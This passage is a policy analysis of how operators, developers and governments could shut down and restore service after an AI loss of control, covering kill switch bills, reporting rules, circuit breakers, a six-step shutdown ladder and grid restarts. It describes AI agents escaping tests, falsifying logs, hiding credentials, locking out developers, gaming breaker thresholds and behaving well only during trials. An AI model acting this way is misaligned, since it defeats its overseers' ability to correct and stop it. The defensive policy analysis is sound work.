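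Even so, the formula implies that an operator that can cheaply cut off its own AI should do so on suspicion, without waiting for the developer or the government to be sure. The AI that schedules a small city's pumps saves about $200,000 a year, so switching to the backup controller for a day costs roughly $550. If a failure could cost $10 million, the utility should disconnect the AI whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds about one in 18,000. Withdrawing the underlying model from every customer in the country would cost far more and should require much stronger evidence.

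### Who can stop what

An operator can usually disconnect an AI system from its own equipment without asking anyone, unless its contract with the vendor restricts this. The plan should name who makes that decision on each shift. The water utility's crew needed 90 minutes in all, including the 15 allowed for a decision. If the shift supervisor may decide alone and takes two minutes, the total falls to 77 minutes, and the tank can safely start the evening peak at about 2.53 metres instead of 2.7, before any allowance for gauge error.

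North American power companies already take orders from an outside body in an emergency. Each region has a reliability coordinator, whose operating instructions the companies must follow unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. If an AI system were overloading a line, the coordinator could order the company to reduce the flow without first finding out why.

Unlike the operator, the developer can stop the model itself, for one account or for everyone. Developers lose revenue and customers when they do this, so they have a reason to hesitate. They also have no control over copies that other people have downloaded.

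Regulators can suspend permissions they have granted, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. Suspension is quick because the permit already exists. A water company generally needs no permit for scheduling software, so its regulator has nothing comparable to suspend.

National governments have the broadest responsibility, but the US government has no law written for loss of control over AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security can issue emergency cybersecurity directives to civilian federal agencies but not to private companies, so the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

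*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity quickly enough. If companies did not cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most developed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, suspend particular users or shut the model down completely. DHS would write the detailed rules within 90 days and, in an emergency, could order a company to use these abilities.

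The law would apply only to a company whose AI system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and to have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These conditions exclude nearly all utilities, as well as narrow programs such as the agents at Aramco's gas plant.

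In the July 13 draft, any of four events outside structured testing could lead to an order:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario occurs, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

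The last event could be quite small. The draft gives disobeying an instruction in critical infrastructure as an example and sets no minimum harm.

DHS would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and its order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules, DHS would also have to consider a graduated scheme for credible risks. The scheme could start with slowing the model down or disabling one capability, then move to suspension or a full shutdown. It could also include moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version, which would help infrastructure only if operators had one of these available.

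A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model earns more each day than the maximum fine, so the fine alone might not persuade it to comply. The government could also go to court.

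The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. If Congress does not, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it.

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the test stopped being controlled once the models got out, and that one of the models was already on sale. Congress could settle the question by covering any AI that leaves its test environment, whether or not customers can buy it.

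### Rival bills

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States, but would let the developer decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the proposal, saying that another study could cause more delay. The Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure.

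Kennedy's approach avoids giving officials power over companies, but it leaves the decision with a party that loses money by shutting down. It would also not help when a developer does not know it has lost control, as happened with OpenAI in July.

On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is mainly about prevention, so it would not settle who may disconnect the AI that a power company already uses.

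California has passed AI oversight laws but has not required a kill switch. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law providing for independent organizations to assess new frontier models and another creating a register of AI auditors. These laws could eventually address RAND's concern that developers largely check themselves. Neither requires a kill switch, unlike SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. On September 18, 2026, he issued an executive order to advance the creation of one.

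### Emergency powers in Britain

In Britain, a proposed amendment would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, has proposed wider emergency powers for AI incidents. Neither idea appears close to becoming law. In September 2026 the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The title quotes one objection, that a British switch would not stop superintelligences created in the United States. That is a fair reason not to rely on such a switch for protection against the most powerful models, but it applies less to an agent that runs in a British data centre and controls British equipment.

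The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a general power to make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need for the regulations must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used this power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so officials would be using it for the first time in an AI emergency that might be over within hours. A dedicated power could name the responsible minister, the companies that must obey and a way to appeal in advance, since there would be no time to work these out during an incident.

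### Who decides, and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object that the proposals leave unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Rep. Ted Lieu had made the opposite case in July, arguing in his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His office described a graduated response based on the severity of an incident.

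Lieu's bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of CISA, the cybersecurity agency that already advises infrastructure operators. But the House and Senate bills give the decision to different people, so Congress has not agreed on who should make it.

The bill is less clear about what an order would shut off. It applies to the company that offers the model, but someone else may be able to stop an incident faster. *AI Kill Switches*, a CSET briefing (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), describes interventions that range from blocking a single internet address to disconnecting a whole data center. According to the briefing, officials would need to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. Officials would also need a way to verify that it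 worked. For an escaped agent, a cloud provider that the bill does not cover might control the intervention.

The objection about justification is the most serious. The July draft requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred" before using the emergency power. This is too strict, because the Secretary could not act when experts see a credible danger but nothing has happened yet. The draft is also too loose, because it sets no standard of proof and requires no independent technical review, even if the Secretary is responding to a small incident by shutting down a model that thousands of companies use.

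Proportionality helps, but the draft ties it to the nature and immediacy of the incident and does not mention the strength of the evidence. The threshold formula suggests a better rule, under which officials could suspend one account on reasonable suspicion, because that would do little harm, but would need strong evidence to withdraw a whole model.

Correcting a mistaken order could take a week or more. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five more days to respond. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the department's silence would count as a refusal. The developer would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review.

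A utility that lost the use of its AI could not appeal under these provisions, although it might suffer more than the developer. The draft requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing emergency orders. Congress could extend the requirement to those orders and also require advance warning to operators when the danger allows.

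In the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen reject the whole approach as bad policy inspired by science fiction. They imagine a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its developer. An order to that developer would then be useless, however clear the law was about who may give it.

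### Incident reporting

Governments can act only on incidents they hear about, and OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach. Several laws now set deadlines for reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act would add another:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
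| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider of the AI system | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed the code and whose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
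| EU's NIS2 directive | The infrastructure operator | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Companies covered by the bill | 15 days |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers that don't face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could easily decide that a harmless early warning falls outside both categories.

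The EU's deadlines are shorter where infrastructure is involved. Its AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. Separate duties for high-risk systems, which are more relevant to AI that controls a water supply, do not apply until December 2027.

NIS2 always requires a first warning within 24 hours, while SB 53 sets that deadline only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. NIS2 also covers serious disruption to a service, whatever the cause. A European water company whose AI cut off a district would have to send a warning within a day, even if it did not yet know that the AI was responsible. NIS2 is a good model for AI reporting because it does not require anyone to decide first whether control was lost.

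All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they would not have made OpenAI notice its escaped agents any sooner. Fifteen days is also far too long to wait in an emergency. Reports on that timescale can show regulators a pattern or warn other users of the same model, but an operator needs to be able to reach someone by phone immediately.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined a version on November 19 that would let states keep stronger laws, but no new bill text has followed.

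### What governments and companies have rehearsed

Few exercises for loss of control are publicly documented. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency, that included elements of a loss of control. It concluded that there was a real gap in how people understood and perceived the consequences. In June 2024 CISA held the first US government tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, followed by a second that September. Both CISA exercises dealt mainly with cyberattacks involving AI systems and tested how agencies and companies would share information. Sharing information would also be useful in a loss of control, but responding to a model that resists its developer requires different decisions from responding to a hacked one.

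AI companies are also preparing, though mainly for the political consequences. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expect it to cut off access to banking, the internet or even power and water, most likely through a cyberattack. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

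The planning includes worst-case scenarios, but according to Curi it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The forecasts come from unnamed insiders and are weak evidence of when an event will happen, but better evidence that the companies think one is plausible. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the companies have also practised the operational side.

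A joint exercise could cheaply test the developer's side of the response. In the scenario, a water utility discovers at three in the morning that its AI agent is ignoring instructions, and calls the developer's emergency line. The exercise would measure how long the utility takes to reach someone who can suspend the agent's account, what proof that person requires, and whether anyone warns the other utilities that use the same model.

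## Shutting a system down and restoring service

When a water utility asks a developer to suspend one agent's account, that agent stops and almost no one else is affected. Stronger measures affect more people, and the strongest would cut off electricity or communications that millions depend on. A plan therefore has to match the shutdown to the danger and set out how to restore service.

### Three ways to stop an AI

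The smallest step is to disconnect the AI from one plant. The utility unplugs the gateway between the AI pump scheduler and the pump controllers, and the backup controller takes over. This protects the plant but doesn't end the incident, because the AI may still be running on the vendor's servers and scheduling pumps elsewhere.

A developer can go further and withdraw the model everywhere, which stops every copy the developer runs, including those at hospitals and power companies where nothing has gone wrong. Withdrawal does not undo what the model has already done. If an agent opened accounts and changed a valve setting on Monday, the accounts and the new setting remain after the developer withdraws the model on Tuesday.

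The last resort is to cut the power or network connections that the AI runs on. This could work when the developer cannot or will not act, but everything else on the same line loses service too. It is also difficult, because powerful AI systems run across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull", in the words of Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

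Each of these approaches has narrow and broad versions, and Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing based on the type of incident. Restricting access to a commercial model may be enough to stop a criminal who is using it. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, which companies would have to coordinate.

### Circuit breakers and escalatory measures

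Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control and escalatory measures for adversarial loss of control.

A circuit breaker is an automatic interruption that people set up in advance and can reset quickly once they find the cause. If 200 water utilities share an AI scheduler, for example, its vendor could install a breaker that blocks the schedules whenever more than 20 utilities would start pumps within a minute of each other. The pumps would run on their backup controllers for half an hour while engineers found the common cause, added a random delay to each start and reset the breaker.

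Gruetzemacher borrows the idea of escalatory measures from nuclear strategy. These are restrictions that someone in authority deliberately imposes and keeps in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. If the scheduler had started the pumps together on purpose, a breaker that reset after half an hour would only let it try again, this time with a rough estimate of the threshold that trips the breaker. Officials might isolate one system, then disconnect part of a network, then shut down infrastructure, with more senior people authorizing each step.

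Operators can install circuit breakers now with fairly little political opposition, because markets, power grids and nuclear plants already have them. Escalatory measures need national-security authority, which takes much longer to arrange. Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, disconnecting the AI by default if they are compromised. This rule suits the pump scheduler, which has a backup controller. Where there is no fallback, a faulty breaker would also interrupt the service, so the operator should build a fallback first.

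Gradual dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher counts as accidental, doesn't fit the scheme. It doesn't cross a threshold on any particular day, and suddenly interrupting the AI would cause the failure people fear. Regular drills without the AI are a better response. He acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds of measures is underdeveloped and that a usable framework needs much more work.

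### Stock market halts and reactor trips

Gruetzemacher's models for an AI circuit breaker include the stock market halt and the reactor trip. For most of the US trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index hit the first threshold on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed after each pause.

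Trading halts work because they give traders time to think, and stopping a market for 15 minutes does little damage. But a badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced trading halts triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many analysts thought traders had rushed to sell before trading halted. AI agents that trade electricity could learn to do the same if they knew the threshold.

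A reactor trip inserts control rods into the core and stops the nuclear chain reaction within seconds. In many designs electromagnets hold the rods up, a simple fail-safe that lets the rods drop if the power fails. But the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6.5% of the reactor's full output. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes nearly 200 megawatts just after the trip, so it still needs cooling.

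In 2011, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically after an earthquake, as designed. A tsunami then disabled the backup power for cooling, and fuel in all three melted. When an AI that balances a grid or cools a chemical reactor is shut down, that work also still has to be done. The shutdown is safe only if something else takes over the work, and the operator should test the shutdown mechanism and the takeover together.

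### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes according to how much critical infrastructure they disrupt:

| Class | Disruption to infrastructure | Measures against an adversary | Measures against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or none beyond a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of one system, another AI sent against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
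| 1 | Substantial restrictions | Cutting up or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

He acknowledges that the boundaries are vague, but he expects a sharp jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that has spread beyond one data center has probably reached many, so closing two or three would rarely be enough.

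Automatic triggers suit Class 0 because a false alarm there is cheap. Suppose a trigger fires by mistake once every ten years. If it stops one facility at a cost of $1 million, the average cost is $100,000 a year. If it shuts down a country's power grid at a cost of $500 billion, the average is $50 billion a year, and people die each time. No plausible monitor is reliable enough to shut down a national grid automatically. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves Class 2 for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future, and requires very high confidence and the highest political authorization.

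He allows an exception for when an AI has already made it impossible for people to carry out a shutdown and a trigger with an extreme threshold might be the only option left. This is the least convincing part of the scheme, because the monitoring that sets off the trigger would have to remain trustworthy after the AI had defeated every other safeguard. His table also lists international shutdowns as Class 2 circuit breakers, although he argues that breakers generally don't suit that class.

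AI companies are already automating the mildest responses. After the Hugging Face incident, Axios reports, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This is clearly right for a test inside OpenAI, where a mistaken shutdown would waste some of the company's time and money. Automatic shutdown is riskier for an agent that a customer relies on to run equipment, because the customer would get no warning. The developer could automatically block the agent's commands and alert the customer at the same time, so that the fallback starts immediately.

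### The six-step ladder

For the most drastic measures, the practical question is who could carry them out. In their Brown University report of October 2026, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an escaped AI as a ladder. Each step has its own actors and its own ways of failing:

1. The developer or the company using the AI detects the problem. This fails if the AI conceals its activity or nobody watches closely enough.
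2. The developer or a cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the AI from networks and cancels its credentials. This fails if the AI has accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on computers that the developer does not control.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it takes time.
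5. The authorities force internet carriers, exchanges and data center operators to disconnect the AI. They would have to reach many companies, one missed connection could be enough for the AI, and their legal powers are unsuitable or untested.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the facility running, or the AI may be using computers in another country.

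Later steps are less precise and more disruptive. Colgan and colleagues think officials would want the last step only if the developer refused to act, could not act or had been compromised, or if people could not agree in time that control had been lost. A capable AI could cause several of these conditions, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown. The earlier steps might therefore fail together, as two safety layers can when they rely on the same gauge.

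Commercial pressure is one reason a developer might hesitate to shut a system down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies have explained away warning signs rather than take profitable models offline. In July, OpenAI stopped the test and deactivated the research model once its security team understood what was happening, which is partial evidence against this claim. But that model was earning nothing from customers, so the decision was easier.

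Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a hypothetical medium-sized firm that licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center, a shared building where companies lease space or computing capacity. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring does not detect this because the agent falsifies the logs. The second step of the ladder fails because nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials, and the third fails because the license gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

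That leaves the building's operator, the networks and the grid. The operator looks like the best choice because it could switch off the firm's machines without affecting the other tenants, provided that its contracts allow this and its staff can be reached at night. Cutting the building's electricity would affect every tenant, and one of them might be storing a hospital's patient records.

The scenario is deliberately moderate. In an emergency that threatened civilization, officials might ignore the law, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge. Legal obstacles matter most when an AI is doing serious harm from a known address and the country is otherwise working normally.

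### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid at best a weak backstop. Part of the problem is legal. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written with the idea that an industrial site might need to be disconnected urgently, or that a computing facility might harm people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

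The main federal emergency authority over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is meant for shortages. It lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate and deliver power. Another section allows emergency orders to protect the grid from electronic attack. A government lawyer might stretch that section to cover an AI that was attacking power companies, but would struggle to make it cover one that was attacking hospitals.

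Officials would also have to find the building where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* likewise suggests that control over energy matters most when dangerous AI activity depends on large, concentrated and visible facilities. Cutting grid power is therefore better suited to stopping a huge training run than to stopping an agent that is already running outside its developer's systems.

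Backup generators can keep a data center running after its grid power is cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened. A site with 48 hours of fuel could run for two days, or longer if more diesel arrived. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the US government told East Coast data centers in July to run on their generators, leaving more grid power for residents' air conditioning. Officials could ask an operator to turn off the generators too, but an operator who agreed to that could just as easily switch off the computers.

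Cutting off large data centers can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia led data centers using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost at once. NERC, the North American grid reliability body, found that the sudden drop in demand raised frequency and voltage, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Whoever orders an emergency shutdown would have to give the grid operator some warning or have the load cut in stages.

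Even a successful power cut may come too late, because copies of the AI may survive elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three ways to counter an AI that has already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools. Vermeer found none of them likely to be reliable.

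Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision, but they do not propose a remedy. Judging by their ladder, Congress could start by giving officials a narrow power to act quickly on particular machines in a data center, and by requiring the operator to keep someone on duty who can switch those machines off. That would make the fourth step quicker and the sixth less necessary.

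### The infrastructure that people live on

Gruetzemacher writes that an AI operating at a global scale needs five kinds of infrastructure: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power, listed roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do to everyone else. People also depend on almost all of them. Shops and pharmacies use networks to order food and medicine, and water works need electricity for their pumps. He expects severe disruption to supply chains if digital infrastructure is down for days, and thinks a Class 2 shutdown could harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water.

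Gruetzemacher's rule is that such measures should be used only if the incident threatens at least as much damage as the response would do. This agrees with the formula for acting on an alarm, in which the threshold rises with the damage a shutdown would do. It also means that stopping an AI becomes harder to justify as operators build it into more services, even if the AI itself does not change. For example, losing an AI that a hospital uses only for billing is a nuisance, but losing it could kill patients if the hospital also uses it to set drug doses and has let the old procedure lapse.

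### Could a kill switch cause the disaster?

Bambauer and Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner that an AI kill switch would not solve the problem its supporters worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

A shutdown switch could cause harm in at least two ways. An official might use it on a false alarm, or a criminal or hostile state might take it over. In both cases, a command meant to stop one dangerous AI would stop a model that thousands of organizations were using normally. The CrowdStrike outage showed how widely one faulty update can disrupt services. If air traffic controllers depended on the same model, a shutdown could leave them without its help while planes were in the air.

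Whether a switch is worth having depends on figures that nobody knows, but an example shows what matters. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI emergency that would cost $500 billion, and the switch would prevent half of these emergencies. The benefit averages

0.001 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $250 million a year

Now suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone uses the switch wrongly, and that this costs $20 billion. The harm averages

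0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million a year

On these figures, Bambauer and Nguyen are right that the switch does more harm than good. But if operators have working fallbacks and a wrongful shutdown costs only $2 billion, the harm from wrongful shutdowns falls to $40 million a year and the switch is clearly worthwhile. The resilience that Bambauer and Nguyen want instead of a kill switch would therefore also make a kill switch safe to have.

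Graduated orders, like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, would reduce the harm further. Requiring two people in different places to approve the broadest orders would make theft and error less likely. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar two-person control, with physical authentication, for restarting energy systems after a shutdown.

Another option is to disconnect only some of the AI's functions. A developer could block every command that its model sends to physical equipment but still let it answer questions. In a hospital, the agent that adjusts the ventilation would stop, but doctors could still use the tool that summarizes patient notes. This is possible only if the functions have separate accounts and permissions, which operators have to set up when they install the AI. It would also not be enough against an AI that could do harm just by persuading people.

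Stocks of food and medicine give responders more time if the response has to go further. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although he says no state has acted on their findings. Some countries keep reserves for ordinary crises, which would be just as useful if a shutdown stopped deliveries. Switzerland, for example, requires companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods and certain medicines. Backup generators can keep hospitals, waterworks and phone masts running, as long as somebody can still deliver fuel.

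Preparation also affects whether leaders act at all. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know the country can survive it. That is plausible, but he does not discuss the risk that leaders who believe a shutdown is harmless may order one too readily. If they are wrong, patients on home oxygen machines would be harmed first.

The critique is strongest against a single national switch that stops a model for everyone at once, and weak against a switch that disconnects a water utility's AI from its pumps. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models suggests that even a broad shutdown need not be a disaster today. It could become one if operators don't maintain their fallbacks.

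### Removing the threat before reconnecting

Once operators have stopped the AI from doing more harm, they will be under pressure to restore service immediately. Gruetzemacher warns that reconnecting everything before removing the threat would recreate the original problem. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from acting freely, from threat neutralization, which ensures that it cannot do so again.

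After an accident, the fix may be as simple as adding random delays to the pump schedules. An adversarial AI is harder to remove, because it may deceive the people looking for it, and a copy may still be dormant somewhere. The surest remedy is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would accept either unless the damage had already been enormous.

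In the colocation scenario, switching off the firm's machines would still leave several hundred organizations with accounts they did not create. Each would have to replace its passwords and keys, delete accounts that no employee can explain, and compare its equipment settings with a copy made before the break-in. A water company could check a few dozen controllers in a day or two, but a hospital system with 50,000 devices would have to start with the ones that can injure a patient.

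The evidence for these checks has to come from sources the AI could not alter, so a log that the agent wrote itself cannot serve as evidence. Better sources are backups that were never connected to the network, records held by the phone or internet company, and a technician who opens the cabinet and reads the setting on the controller.

Gruetzemacher suggests then restarting equipment in a safe mode, which allows diagnosis but not normal operation. A plant might first run with its sensors on and its controls operated manually. Staff would next turn on the conventional controllers, then the links to the office network, and last the connections to outside vendors. If something goes wrong after a step, they know which connection to check.

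Operators can also restore some kinds of infrastructure before others. Gruetzemacher points out that if officials have cut both power and networks, they can restore the power and leave the suspect networks disconnected. People would get light, water and refrigeration back while the AI remained contained.

### How Spain and Portugal restarted their grid

The Iberian blackout shows how long it can take to restore power even when nobody has to search for a hostile AI. At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, lost electricity within seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the failure to voltages that rose too high and disconnected generators one after another.

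Most power stations need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and control systems. After a total blackout, operators therefore have to restart the grid using power from a neighbouring grid or from a station capable of a black start, which is a start without outside power. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because a battery or small diesel generator is enough to open the gates and let water turn the turbines.

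The grid company connects the first station to a line and adds a small group of customers. Then it starts another station, adds more customers and repeats the process, which creates an electrical island. It has to go slowly because a small island has little energy stored in its spinning machines. By the formula for falling frequency, an island with 2 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy that suddenly takes on 20 megawatts of demand slows by

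50 × 0.02 / (2 × 2) = 0.25 hertz a second

unless its generators respond. On a grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds, the same 20 megawatts would have a hundredth of the effect. When two islands are stable, operators match their frequency and voltage and join them.

Spain restored power with help from France and Morocco. According to ENTSO-E, operators restored the first line from France at 12:44 p.m., 11 minutes after the blackout, and the link to Morocco at 1:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric stations began black starts within the first hour. Portugal borders only Spain, so it had to rely on its own stations at first. Two of them completed black starts at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m., after earlier attempts had failed, and operators restored a line from Spain at 6:36.

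Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 12:22 a.m., nearly 12 hours after the blackout. Spain finished at about 4 a.m., after roughly 15 and a half hours. Spain's main employers' association estimated that the blackout cost the Spanish economy €1.6 billion.

The blackout did much less harm than it could have because hospitals had generators and power returned within a day. Mobile networks failed in many places as batteries ran down, and thousands of passengers were stuck on trains. Spain's four operating nuclear reactors shut down automatically and used diesel generators for cooling. News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including a family who apparently died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a home generator.

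A deliberate shutdown in an AI emergency would probably take longer to reverse than the Iberian blackout. Spain could draw power from France and Morocco, but if governments had shut down several countries together, there might be no working neighbour to draw from. The Iberian operators also trusted their own control systems, whereas if an AI might have altered the settings at every substation, crews would have to check each one before switching it on. But a planned shutdown could leave some stations running as islands, and those places would not need a black start.

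The investigation took far longer than the restart. The Spanish government published its findings, which ruled out a cyberattack, on June 17, seven weeks after the blackout. Operators cannot wait that long to restore power, so they need equipment they can trust before they know the cause, such as breakers that crews can work by hand and conventional controllers that the AI never had permission to change.

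### Restoring services in order of need

The first electricity after a blackout goes to other power stations and the substations that connect them, because no one else can be supplied without them. Nuclear plants also need outside power early, so that their cooling does not depend on diesel generators for long. After that, it makes sense to supply hospitals with little fuel left, water and sewage pumps, and the phone network that repair crews use, before homes and ordinary businesses.

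When operators decide which service to restore first, how long each can safely wait matters as much as how important it is. If a hospital has enough fuel for 40 hours and a pumping station serves a tank that will be empty in three, the pumping station should get power first, even though the hospital is more important. A useful plan lists how long each service can last without power, and operators update the list during the emergency.

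Data centers need different restoration priorities depending on what they do. A data center that carries emergency calls or runs the grid company's restoration software may have to come back online early, with its AI systems still off. One that mainly serves AI models can wait, because it uses a lot of scarce power and may be where the problem started.

### Deciding whether the AI returns

The AI is the last component to restore because the service is already running without it. This gives the operator time to investigate what failed and whether a repair has removed the cause. If nobody can explain the incident, those who want to restore the AI should have to show that it is safe to do so.

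A trial period provides some evidence, but less than people tend to assume. Suppose the AI has a probability p of failing on any given day, and it runs for n days without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

p = 3 / n

After 90 days without a failure, the utility can say with 95% confidence only that the AI fails on fewer than about one day in 30. Showing with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one day in 10,000 would take 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years. If 200 utilities pooled their trials of the same version, they would need 150 days, provided their conditions were similar and their failures independent. The calculation does not work for an AI that behaves well only until the trial ends.

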